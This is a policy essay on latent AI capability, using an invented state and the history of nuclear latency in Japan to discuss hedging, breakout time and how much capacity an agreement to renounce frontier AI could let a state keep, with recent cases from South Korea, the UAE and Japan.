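# Latent AI capability: what a state keeps when it renounces frontier AI, and how much an agreement can allow

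## What a state gives up and what it keeps when it renounces frontier AI

Latent AI capability is a state's ability to build advanced artificial intelligence fairly soon, without having built it. It matters for proposed agreements to slow or stop work on frontier AI, which covers the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date and the development of more capable ones. A state that joined such an agreement would stop this work but keep the people, machines and companies that had done it, and could use them to start again. Scholars of nuclear weapons use the term "latency" for the same situation in countries that could build a bomb but have not done so.

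Estmark is an invented state with thirty million people and a respectable AI sector. Its data centres hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Three of its universities train machine-learning researchers. Two of its companies build AI models, and last year the larger one came within a few months of the best in the world. Estmark now signs an agreement with the major powers. For ten years, nobody on its territory may carry out a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP or work on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the computing needed for a given capability. In return, Estmark gets some money and a say in how the agreement works. Its other AI activity continues. The universities still teach, the data centres still rent out machines, and the two companies still sell their existing models.

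Explaining what Estmark has given up requires a few technical terms. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and engineers measure its size in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The run produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. Training a large model requires a great deal of compute at once. Serving the finished model to customers uses the same sort of chips, but fewer at a time, so a data centre that does one job can usually do some of the other.

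An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. Estmark's whole stock of chips can therefore perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in training. A run at the agreement's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about three days, and a run ten times larger, which the agreement forbids, would take about a month. Estmark would also need data, a method that works and people who had done it before, all of which it has on the day it signs.

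Estmark has given up its next models and whatever income, security and standing they would have brought. It will feel that loss later, while it has what it keeps from the first day. The size of the loss depends a good deal on whether everyone else has stopped too.

### Capability and intention

Renunciation is a state's commitment not to develop AI beyond an agreed level, either for a fixed term or indefinitely. Latency, or latent capability, is the ability to build the renounced technology fairly soon without having built it. A state can have latency whatever its intentions, even by accident. Hedging means deliberately keeping or building latency to preserve the option of developing the technology later.

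Suppose the Estmark cabinet keeps the data centres because hospitals and banks run on them. Now suppose instead that the cabinet has quietly paid the larger company to keep its old training team together in case the agreement collapses. Estmark is hedging only in the second case, but an inspector couldn't tell that from the chips, which are the same in both. The inspector might find evidence of the hedge in payroll records or cabinet minutes.

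The other parties have reason to care about latent capability even in a state they trust, because its government can change. A cabinet that signed in good faith can lose the next election, and its successor would inherit all of the state's chips.

They fear breakout, which means leaving or violating a renunciation in order to build what the state had renounced. It can happen openly, after formal notice of withdrawal, or in secret. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the state has the capability. The response window is the time the other parties have to act on a breakout before it gives a decisive advantage. People easily confuse the two. Suppose Estmark needs eight months to build a model that would be decisive as soon as it worked, and its neighbours notice after five. The breakout time is then eight months, and the response window is three.

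The central trade-off is over how much Estmark keeps. The assets it keeps reduce its loss from signing, because they still earn money and insure it against cheating by others, so it needs less compensation. They also shorten the time it would need to return to frontier AI, which makes its promise worth less to everyone else. If Estmark keeps an amount *k*, its loss is *L(k)* and the value of its promise to the other parties is *V(k)*, counted in the same money. A deal is possible only where *V(k)* is at least as large as *L(k)*, with the compensation somewhere between the two. Both fall as *k* rises, so it makes sense to let Estmark keep more only while its loss falls faster than the value of its promise. This is ordinary bargaining logic rather than a finding about AI, and nobody has measured either curve.

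### The situation in late 2026

No real state is in Estmark's position. As of early December 2026, no treaty requires any state to forgo frontier AI, though researchers have drafted some. Some companies have promised to go more slowly, and the United States and China have agreed to talk.

The company promises date from September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, laid out three steps. Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators standing access like that of employees. The second, limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and the third, coordination with authoritarian governments, depend on others. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training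 or technical progress". Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back that company's development in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

At the end of the month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

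Anthropic has since gone somewhat further. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait before it uses any frontier-advancing model for research into better ones. Six weeks is a significant delay for a company whose American rivals are, by Amodei's estimate, rarely more than a few months away. But it is far from renunciation, because Anthropic kept its staff, chips and weights and can resume whenever it chooses. Since the company gave up so little, its promise offers little assurance to a rival who cannot check it. Amodei seems aware of this, as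 the September essay treats the embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping outright "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because, it argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, and the White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The two sides also agreed on a channel for warning each other of incidents, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear what sort of incident would justify using it. The Chinese government's version of the announcement, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On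 AI* (2026), uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" but otherwise has nearly the same wording. Both governments promised a further exchange in November. As of the middle of that month, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the Dialogue's agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists shared testing methods and the alert channel. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the Dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

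Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved in the decision. This rule covers how armed forces use AI, so a state could follow it fully while building the most powerful system in the world. The AsiaOne report mentions no separate session of the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

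Washington has a policy on other countries' latency, though it doesn't call it that and the policy involves no promises. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne quotes Bessent on a "paucity of orders" for the best Nvidia chip that China may still buy under licence, while Chinese firms try to develop their own. Bessent thinks they are probably many years behind. If they catch up, China will have a source of compute that no foreign government can cut off, and a later agreement would have to take that supply as given.

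The analysts who spoke to ABC News doubted that the two powers could go further soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University pointed out that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI vital to global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

### Why the comparison is with nuclear weapons

No state has renounced frontier AI, so researchers have to look elsewhere for evidence, usually to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this. Their starting point is that both technologies promise large benefits and could harm whole societies, and that great powers compete over both. Both also depend on something physical that a government can try to control, since a bomb needs fissile material and a frontier model needs very large numbers of advanced chips.

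In the case of latency, a more specific reason is that AI has no track record like that of nuclear technology. Many states, with Japan as the standard example, have renounced nuclear weapons while running civil nuclear industries that would help them build one, and decades of records show how their neighbours and inspectors responded. The literature has paid little attention to latency so far. Hatz sorts the 43 works under the early development of the technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules, with no separate heading for latency.

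In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which states would hand all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, attribute this to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance, and they warn that AI proposals which lock in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. Latent capability gives rivals a specific reason for that complaint, though this is an inference and not their argument. If every state had surrendered its nuclear plants in 1946, the United States would still have been the only country whose engineers had built a bomb. A frontier AI agreement signed now would leave a similar gap between states whose engineers have trained frontier models and states whose engineers have not. The later and much more successful Treaty on the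 Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons let its non-nuclear members keep civil nuclear industries under inspection.

The main objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Several of the critics whom Hatz cites raise this objection, and it is a serious one for renunciation. A country can give up the bomb without losing any electricity. It can even give up enrichment, the process that turns uranium into reactor fuel or, taken further, into bomb material, and buy its fuel abroad. Estmark cannot separate civilian from military uses so easily. The model it has promised not to build would have been a better version of the one its hospitals, banks and software firms already use, and the same model, with the same weights, may be both a better chemist and a better designer of poisons. So Estmark probably loses much more by renouncing frontier AI than a state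 loses by renouncing the bomb, and negotiators have to choose a numerical threshold to separate what it may keep from what it must stop.

The objection is weaker against the comparison with enrichment plants, which are also dual-use. The nuclear cases that bear on latency concern these plants rather than warheads, and Estmark's data centres are much more like an enrichment plant than a bomb.

The critics list other differences: software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, experts disagree about the danger, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful because it supplies concepts, helps identify policies that would fail for AI, and makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. That seems right for the terms latency, hedging and breakout, which apply to Estmark without much strain. But the comparison does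 not help with quantities. An estimate of how many months Estmark would need to train a model has to come from evidence about chips, people and methods, not from how many years a given country would have needed to build a bomb.

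## Nuclear latency and the case of Japan

The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium whose atoms split in a chain reaction. Natural uranium is unsuitable because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains such a reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually in gas centrifuges. Power reactors typically need 3 to 5 per cent. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI gives 20 per cent as the lowest level generally thought practicable for a weapon, and weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 per cent. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel as it burns, and reprocessing dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically.

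Like enrichment, reprocessing has a civil use, because separated plutonium can go back into a reactor as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. A state can run either kind of plant under inspection without breaking any promise, even though it has then overcome the main obstacle to building a bomb, so scholars usually treat enrichment and reprocessing as the test of nuclear latency.

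Some older measures of nuclear latency used general industrial indicators, such as steel output, nitric acid production and the number of physicists. On one such index, Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela had the highest possible score in 2001, although none of them could make fissile material. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, instead listed every enrichment and reprocessing plant they could find for the years 1939 to 2012. Their Nuclear Latency dataset records each plant's dates, size and type, whether it served a military purpose, whether it began in secret and whether inspectors had access. The original version has 241 plants, and version 1.2 (*nl_1.2_df*) has 253.

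Thirty-one countries had at least one plant, and ten of them went on to build nuclear weapons. The other 21 are weaker evidence than they seem that a state can hold a capability without using it, because 22 of the 31 built plants at least partly for military purposes. At least a dozen states therefore took some steps towards a bomb and then stopped, or had to stop.

The dataset does not cover weapon design, conventional explosives or missiles, and it leaves out any secret plants that nobody has found. About 40 per cent of the entries are laboratories, some of which could produce only tiny amounts of plutonium, and a user who wants to exclude them has to filter by size. Because the dataset counts plants rather than material, a state that closed its last plant but kept tonnes of plutonium in storage would drop out of the count.

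### What Japan has

Japan is the usual example of a latent nuclear state mainly because of the plutonium it holds. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), put the country's separated plutonium at about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan. The rest was in Britain (21.7 tonnes) and France (12.8 tonnes), where Japanese power companies had sent spent fuel for reprocessing. Japan separated no plutonium during the year and its reactors burned none, but the domestic stock grew by 15 per cent because 1.3 tonnes arrived from France as finished MOX fuel.

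Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assume that a state might make a bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium. At that rate, the plutonium in Japan would be enough for about 1,200 bombs. This figure is only a rough guide, because only about two-thirds of the plutonium is fissile isotopes, and much of it is already mixed with uranium, so chemists would have to separate it again and turn it into metal. But a dozen bombs would need only about 100 kilograms, or one per cent of what Japan holds at home.

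Japan is the only state without nuclear weapons that has a programme to reprocess its spent fuel, as Acton (2015) points out in *Wagging the Plutonium Dog*. Germany, by comparison, had about 130 tonnes of plutonium in spent fuel at the end of 2024 and practically none that had been separated.

Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has never opened commercially. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, construction delays had already pushed its start to November 2008, and the date is now 2027. The furnaces that seal the waste in glass failed in testing, and after the Fukushima accident of 2011 a new regulator wrote stricter rules and took years to apply them. The cost has reached ¥2.94 trillion, up from a 1989 estimate of ¥760 billion. In September, a Japan Times report, reposted by nuclear-news as *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power,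 but headwinds remain* (2026), described the whole fuel-cycle policy as lacking a clear path forward.

Acton warned in 2015 that within a decade Japan would probably be producing more plutonium than its reactors could use. The stockpile has instead fallen from about 47 tonnes to 44.4, largely because delays have kept Rokkasho shut. If it opens, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), a government advisory body, expects it to recover up to 0.6 tonnes in fiscal year 2027 and 1.4 tonnes in 2028, which would bring the total to about 45 tonnes by March 2029. The factory that will turn this plutonium into fuel will not start production until 2030, so the new plutonium will accumulate inside Japan, where it adds most to the country's nuclear latency. At full capacity, which the operator hopes to reach in 2032, Rokkasho could separate about 8 tonnes a year.

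Japan also enriches uranium at Rokkasho with centrifuges of its own design, though only one of the plant's seven cascades was running in early 2026. *Japan's Nuclear Latency* (Albessard, 2022) also counts the space programme, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit has much in common with a long-range missile. In March 2026 Japan deployed the first of its upgraded Type 12 missiles, which should have a range of more than 1,000 kilometres. They carry conventional warheads, and any nuclear warhead for them would have to be small.

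Albessard reports that analysts have often said Japan would need six months to a year to build a weapon, and defines breakout time as the time a state needs to produce the material for its first bomb. By that definition, Japan's breakout time should be close to zero, because the plutonium already exists. The six to twelve months make sense only as an estimate of the remaining work, which includes making the plutonium metal, designing the device and perfecting the explosives that compress the metal. Politicians and commentators who speak of "a short time" rarely specify what Japan would have by then. A crude device would come first. A warhead that fits on a missile would take longer, and a force that could survive a Chinese attack would take much longer still.

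Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon also depend on how much weapons knowledge the analyst thinks it has. Albessard (2026), in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, judges that the country has not fully mastered detonation, metallurgy or miniaturization. An analyst who expects its engineers to learn these quickly will estimate a shorter time. Japan has not tried to build a weapon since 1945, so there is no record to show which estimate is right.

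### What holds Japan back

Japan's legal barriers to nuclear weapons are weaker than they look. The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 limits nuclear research and use to peaceful purposes, but parliament could amend it. In 1967 the prime minister, Eisaku Sato, announced three non-nuclear principles: Japan would not possess, produce or admit nuclear weapons. Parliament adopted them in 1971, but as a resolution, which has no legal force. Sato privately called them "nonsense" to the American ambassador. In 2016 Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, argued that the pacifist constitution does not rule out nuclear weapons within the minimum needed for self-defence.

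Japan's treaty obligations are firmer. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 and accepts the IAEA's fullest form of inspection. In June 2026 the agency again concluded that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. But a member may leave the treaty if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Acton also stresses that inspections can detect a diversion but cannot prevent it.

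Foreign suppliers also have leverage over Japan, which has no uranium of its own and buys it from Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan and others. Japan's agreements with the United States and other main suppliers restrict nuclear material to peaceful use, so a bomb programme would endanger the fuel supply of its nuclear power stations. Britain and France would presumably keep the 34.5 tonnes of Japanese plutonium they hold.

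The strongest restraint is probably strategic. The United States has promised to defend Japan with all its forces, including nuclear ones, and Japan could lose that protection if it built a bomb. Albessard (2026) considers it inconceivable that China, North Korea and Russia would fail to notice or respond to a weapons programme. Japan would then spend months or years in more danger than before, with a damaged alliance and no usable weapon. Public opinion also favours restraint. In a 1969 poll, 72 per cent opposed acquiring nuclear weapons and 16 per cent favoured it. In 2023, two-thirds supported efforts towards nuclear disarmament, while 85 per cent wanted to keep the American guarantee.

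### The debate of 2025 and 2026

That guarantee has looked less certain since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, and the Japanese debate has widened. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi declined to confirm that the three principles would survive a review of the national security strategy. A month later the press reported that one of her advisers had said Japan should possess nuclear weapons. Since July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, has repeatedly called for a discussion of nuclear policy "without taboo".

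In October Takaichi told parliament that the government still upheld the principles but that their wording in the new strategy was open to discussion, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), which relays a Japanese newspaper. By early November the leading option was to keep all three principles but let nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency, according to Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026), which cites the Japanese news agency Kyodo. The government plans to finish the strategy by the end of the year.

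Most of this argument is about American weapons on American ships and aircraft. An emergency exception would change little in practice, since a secret Cold War understanding had already permitted port calls, and a foreign minister said in 2010 that the government of the day might have to allow such a visit. Nor would it add to Japan's plutonium or shorten the work on a warhead. Yet Lu (2026), in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a column for China's state news agency, calls such an exception the easiest first step towards Japan's nuclear ambitions. The column is poor evidence of what Japan intends, but it shows how a rival can present a modest policy change as a step towards nuclear weapons when the state making it has tonnes of plutonium at home.

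### Is Japan hedging?

Many scholars think Japan keeps its latency on purpose. Ariel Levite, who wrote the most widely used definition of nuclear hedging, called Japan its most salient example. The best evidence is a 1969 foreign ministry paper, which stated that Japan would not have nuclear weapons for the time being but would always keep the "economic and technical potential to manufacture nuclear weapons". Richard Samuels and James Schoff read this as the start of a consistent policy of relying first on the American guarantee and keeping Japan's own capability as a fallback.

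In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister, argued for keeping Japan's commercial reactors because they would let the country make a warhead quickly, and called them "a tacit nuclear deterrent". A state may be able to deter others without having a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that states with latent capability were nearly 40 per cent less likely to become the target of a military dispute, though they present this as a preliminary correlation.

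Sato also commissioned a report on the bomb itself, written between 1968 and 1970. It noted that half of Japan's population and its main industries occupied a fifth of its territory, so a few strikes could paralyse the country. It also predicted public opposition and diplomatic isolation, and advised against building a weapon. The Defense Agency reached the same conclusion in 1995. These studies show that governments took the option seriously enough to assess its consequences, but not that anyone built the plutonium industry in order to have that option. Japan had made reprocessing a goal in 1956, eight years before China's first nuclear test and thirteen before the foreign ministry's paper.

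Acton's rival explanation begins with the politics of Aomori, the poor northern prefecture that contains the Rokkasho plant. Several national development schemes there had collapsed before the power companies proposed the plant in 1984, and local officials feared that this one would leave them with only other people's nuclear waste, so they demanded promises. In 1995 the governor kept a ship carrying waste from France out of port for a day until the national government pledged that Aomori would not become a permanent dump. In 1998 the plant's operator agreed that if reprocessing became extremely difficult, it would take measures including removing the spent fuel from the site, which now holds almost 3,000 tonnes of it.

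In 2012, Japan chose to continue reprocessing because of these promises. After Fukushima, Yoshihiko Noda's government wanted to phase out nuclear power, and its atomic energy commission advised that reprocessing should then end too. Aomori's governor lobbied five ministers, and the chairman of Rokkasho's village council threatened to expel the fuel and refuse further waste from Europe, which Japan had a contractual duty to take back. A week later, the government announced that it would end nuclear power but continue reprocessing, and the only reason it gave for continuing was its commitments to Aomori. This policy would have left Japan with plutonium and no reactors to burn it in.

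Other pressures also favored reprocessing. The reactors' cooling pools were on average more than two-thirds full, and the reprocessing plant's operator owed ¥920 billion that it could repay only by running the plant. Acton found no evidence that a wish to keep a weapons option played any part in the decision.

One could object that a government that wanted such an option would be unlikely to record it in the minutes. Noda's party was also more dovish than the Liberal Democrats, who have governed for most of the time since 1955, so its motives may not be typical. Acton accepts that the programme may have begun partly as a hedge. Critics might also argue that reprocessing makes little economic sense, but the sources conflict on its cost. According to Acton, the commission's figures show that reprocessing costs more than burying the fuel directly, while the World Nuclear Association, an industry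 body, reports that a review by the same commission found it about 20 per cent cheaper.

The stockpile is evidence against a deliberate plan. A government that wanted a quick route to the bomb would need a few hundred kilograms of plutonium close at hand and people practising the metallurgy. Japan has 44 tonnes, over three-quarters of it in Europe, and its large reprocessing plant was designed to produce plutonium already mixed with uranium. This looks much more like an energy policy that went wrong and proved very hard to stop. Albessard's 2022 study argued that Japan deliberately maintains its latency for diplomatic leverage, whereas the 2026 study holds that nobody can prove a coordinated strategy at the highest levels. On the present evidence, some Japanese leaders have valued the weapons option and talked it up, but local bargains and unpaid loans have done more to keep the plutonium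 programme going.

### What carries over to AI

None of these sources discusses AI, so applying them to it is inference. The story of Aomori transfers best. Estmark, the invented state that has renounced frontier AI, has data centres with lenders, electricity contracts and towns that depend on their tax revenue. If an agreement let Estmark keep all of them at first but required it to close half after five years, even a sincere government might be unable to do so. Acton advises states considering reprocessing to design their programmes so that they do not become trapped. For AI, that would mean setting the limit before anyone builds up to it.

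Motives would probably be hard to read in the case of AI too. Historians still disagree about whether Japan is hedging, even with half a century of hindsight, leaked studies and some open archives. Estmark's neighbours would have less evidence and less time, so they would be unwise to accept terms that were safe only if Estmark was not considering a return to frontier AI.

Japan's restraint also depends on the American security guarantee, which gives the country much of the protection it might otherwise seek from a bomb. Estmark might want something similar, perhaps assured access to an ally's best models or a promise of defence against attacks that use frontier AI. The recent debate in Tokyo suggests that a state will hold back only as long as it trusts such a guarantee.

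Other features of Japan's case do not apply to AI. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the Cabinet Office's accounts for 2025 record a discrepancy of 3.2 kilograms at the reprocessing plants. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so it creates no such discrepancy. Distance also matters less for AI. Japan could not build a bomb from plutonium stored in France, but Estmark could rent chips in a French data centre and use them from home.

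Japan and Estmark differ most in the last step. To turn its plutonium into a weapon, Japan would have to do a good deal of work that it has not done before and that has no civil purpose. An inspector who found people shaping plutonium metal would recognize it as weapons work. Estmark's larger company has already trained a model within months of the best in the world, so in this respect Estmark is closer to a state that built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them than to Japan. A forbidden training run would also use the same chips and staff as a permitted one, and could look exactly the same for the first three days.

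## Kinds of hedging and their counterparts in national AI programmes

In the 1960s forecasters warned that dozens of states would soon have nuclear weapons, but only ten have ever built them. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite attributed the shortfall partly to hedging by states that had neither fully committed to building the bomb nor given it up. Levite defines hedging as having, or seeming to have, an option to build nuclear weapons within weeks or a few years using the state's own technical capacity. To an outsider this can look like slow progress towards a weapon, even if the state stays at the same point for decades. Levite gave the United States most of the credit for nuclear restraint because it created a political climate that encouraged restraint.

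Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, added another explanation, that some of the supposed seekers had never really wanted the bomb. Intelligence agencies and scholars saw nuclear activity and inferred a wish for weapons without seriously considering other motives. Anyone listing AI hedgers could make the same mistake.

### Narang's three kinds

In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Vipin Narang (2017) asked how states pursue nuclear weapons, where most earlier scholars had asked why. A later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, extended the argument. According to Dizikes (2022), in *A look at how countries go nuclear, and why some do not*, it covers 29 states that made some effort toward nuclear weapons, 19 of which specifically tried to develop them.

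Narang sorts the hedgers by whether they face an acute security threat and, if they do, whether a great power has formally promised to protect them.

A state that faces no acute threat is a technical hedger. Brazil, for example, has pieces of a nuclear programme in place but has not turned them into a weapon. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022), a review of Narang's book, quotes Narang's summary of the attitude as "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never".

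A threatened state with a protector is an insurance hedger. It will build the bomb "if X happens", and X is usually the loss of the protector. Narang's main example is Japan, whose plutonium stockpile would help it build a bomb sooner. He says that whenever the region becomes more dangerous, Japanese leaders hint in public at going nuclear and Washington renews its guarantee. So Japan can benefit from the hedge without ever building a bomb. West Germany gained even more by inducing the United States to lend it nuclear weapons, as another review, *Seeking The Bomb* (Switzer, 2024), recounts.

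A state is a hard hedger if it faces a threat, has no protector, and cannot agree at home on whether to build a bomb. Sweden, which faced a Soviet threat and was not in NATO, pursued a bomb until the late 1960s. In Narang's account, it stopped because Swedes doubted that the bomb would make them safer; technical difficulty and foreign pressure were not decisive.

If such a state reached agreement at home, Narang would expect it to stop hedging and start building. A state too strong for others to stop can build openly, which Narang calls sprinting. A weaker one has to hide the work or find a patron willing to tolerate it. Narang calls the latter sheltered pursuit, as when the United States tolerated Pakistan's programme because it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

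### Signs to look for in an AI programme

Thompson (2021), in *An Analysis of Nuclear Acquisition Theory Hedging Strategies*, describes five indicators that Narang also suggested for identifying which strategy a state is following: production of fissile material, theoretical work on weapon design, delivery vehicles, declared interest in weapons, and intent. An analyst can observe the first four, at least in principle, but has to infer intent. Thompson considers intent arguably the hardest to determine, because a state that hedges for a long time rarely wants to specify what would make it break out.

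Narang wrote about nuclear weapons, so applying the scheme to AI is inference. The threat might be a hostile neighbour with frontier models. The guarantee might be an ally's promise of model access or defence, which Estmark might want. The renounced step would be the large training run and research on better training methods.

| Kind | What the state builds | What officials say | Work at the renounced step |
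|---|---|---|---|
| Technical (no acute threat) | Data centres, university courses and modest models, all with civil customers | They talk about growth and industry and name no trigger | Little or none |
| Insurance (threat and protector) | More than civil demand explains, such as idle chips or a training team on standby | They name a trigger, probably the loss of access or protection | Practice runs just below the limit |
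| Hard (threat, no protector) | Everything a frontier run needs | They argue openly about whether to go ahead | Preparation for the run itself, probably in secret |

Work on the step a state has renounced should be the strongest sign of hedging, but it is also the hardest to apply because no state yet has a limit to stay below. For now, an analyst can only ask how far a state is from the frontier and whether it stopped there on purpose.

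### South Korea

South Korea's science ministry launched a national project in June 2025 to build foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many uses. The project aimed for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Fifteen consortia applied, and five won places that August. Judges eliminate the weakest roughly every six months, while the state helps the others with chips and data.

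The tournament's rule that teams build their models from scratch is good evidence of hedging. The ministry praised the teams for trying to do so, according to *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (The Korea Times, 2025). *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that the government disqualified Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, for using image and sound components from the Chinese firm Alibaba. Naver said it could replace them at any time. A government that only wanted a useful Korean model would have little reason to object to borrowed parts. The rule makes more sense if the government was paying for the ability to train a model without foreign help.

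In June 2026 Washington briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. The following month South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a Korean cybersecurity model for the end of the year. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) links this plan to the cut-off. In October the ministry announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, of which 3.9 trillion won should buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, explained the change of course by saying that the competition had entered a new phase when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

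This looks much like an insurance hedger reacting to a greater threat and a less reliable protector. But Korean officials gave these reasons after the events, whereas an insurance hedger names its condition beforehand. A simpler explanation for why Korea had no frontier model to begin with is that it tried to build one and fell short. In August the best model in the tournament scored 47 points on an index of model ability, while the leading American models scored between 61 and 63. Meeting the 95 per cent target would have taken more than 57, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University says the original purpose was to build a frontier model, by the standards of the time. Narang's hedgers stop short by choice, whereas Korea was trying to meet a published target and missed it by about ten points.

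Since October South Korea has fitted none of the three kinds of hedging, because it is openly trying to reach the frontier. It isn't a sprinter either, because, as Kan and colleagues point out, it cannot make competitive AI chips, so the United States could obstruct the project by withholding them. Sheltered pursuit comes closer, since the supplier is an American company, but that category applies only when a patron has agreed to overlook a ban, and nobody has banned frontier AI.

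The older project will continue alongside the new one, with more emphasis on industry-specific models. Lee (2026) explains in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that ending it could damage the skills and companies Korea has built up over the past year. The ministry also wants the older project's people and technology to support the frontier project. Suppose South Korea then signed the same agreement as Estmark, with its limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and cancelled only the frontier project. It would still have trained teams working on permitted models. If it also kept the 10,000 chips, they could complete a run at the limit in about a month, even if each were no faster than an H100. Its neighbours would see a well-prepared hedge, even though South Korea had not planned one.

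### The United Arab Emirates and Japan

In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside America. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a technology agreement between the two governments, with the Emirati company G42 leading a consortium that includes American partners. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that two buildings, totalling 200 megawatts, are complete.

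The Emirates face an acute threat. Six people told Reuters that, after Iranian attacks, the country began quietly revising its plan for the campus and reconsidering where and how to build critical infrastructure (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). An agreement about technology is not a promise of defence, so Narang's two questions would make the country a candidate for hard hedging. Yet it isn't building what a hard hedger would. The campus ties the country more closely to American suppliers and gives it less independence than the size of the project suggests. The nearest nuclear parallel may be West Germany, which had its protector's weapons on its soil but could not have used them alone.

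Emirati laboratories also train their own models, such as Abu Dhabi's Falcon series. These may matter more for latency than the buildings, because training them gives local engineers practice at the step that a renunciation would forbid. The models could be signs of technical hedging, but they could equally be a bid for prestige or a way to serve Arabic speakers better.

Japan is an interesting test because Narang has already classified its nuclear strategy. Its neighbours and its ally are the same for AI, so the answers to the two questions again point to insurance hedging. Its statements about AI are closer to technical hedging. Park lists Japan with Britain, Canada and the European Union among governments investing in domestic models and computing infrastructure to rely less on foreign providers. Since 2024 Japan's economy ministry has helped local developers pay for computing through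 its GENIAC programme. Reducing dependence is a standing aim that is not conditional on any future event. When the questions and the signs point to different types of hedging, the signs deserve more weight because they concern the AI programme itself. On that basis Japan is a technical hedger in AI, if it is hedging at all.

### Latency that nobody chose

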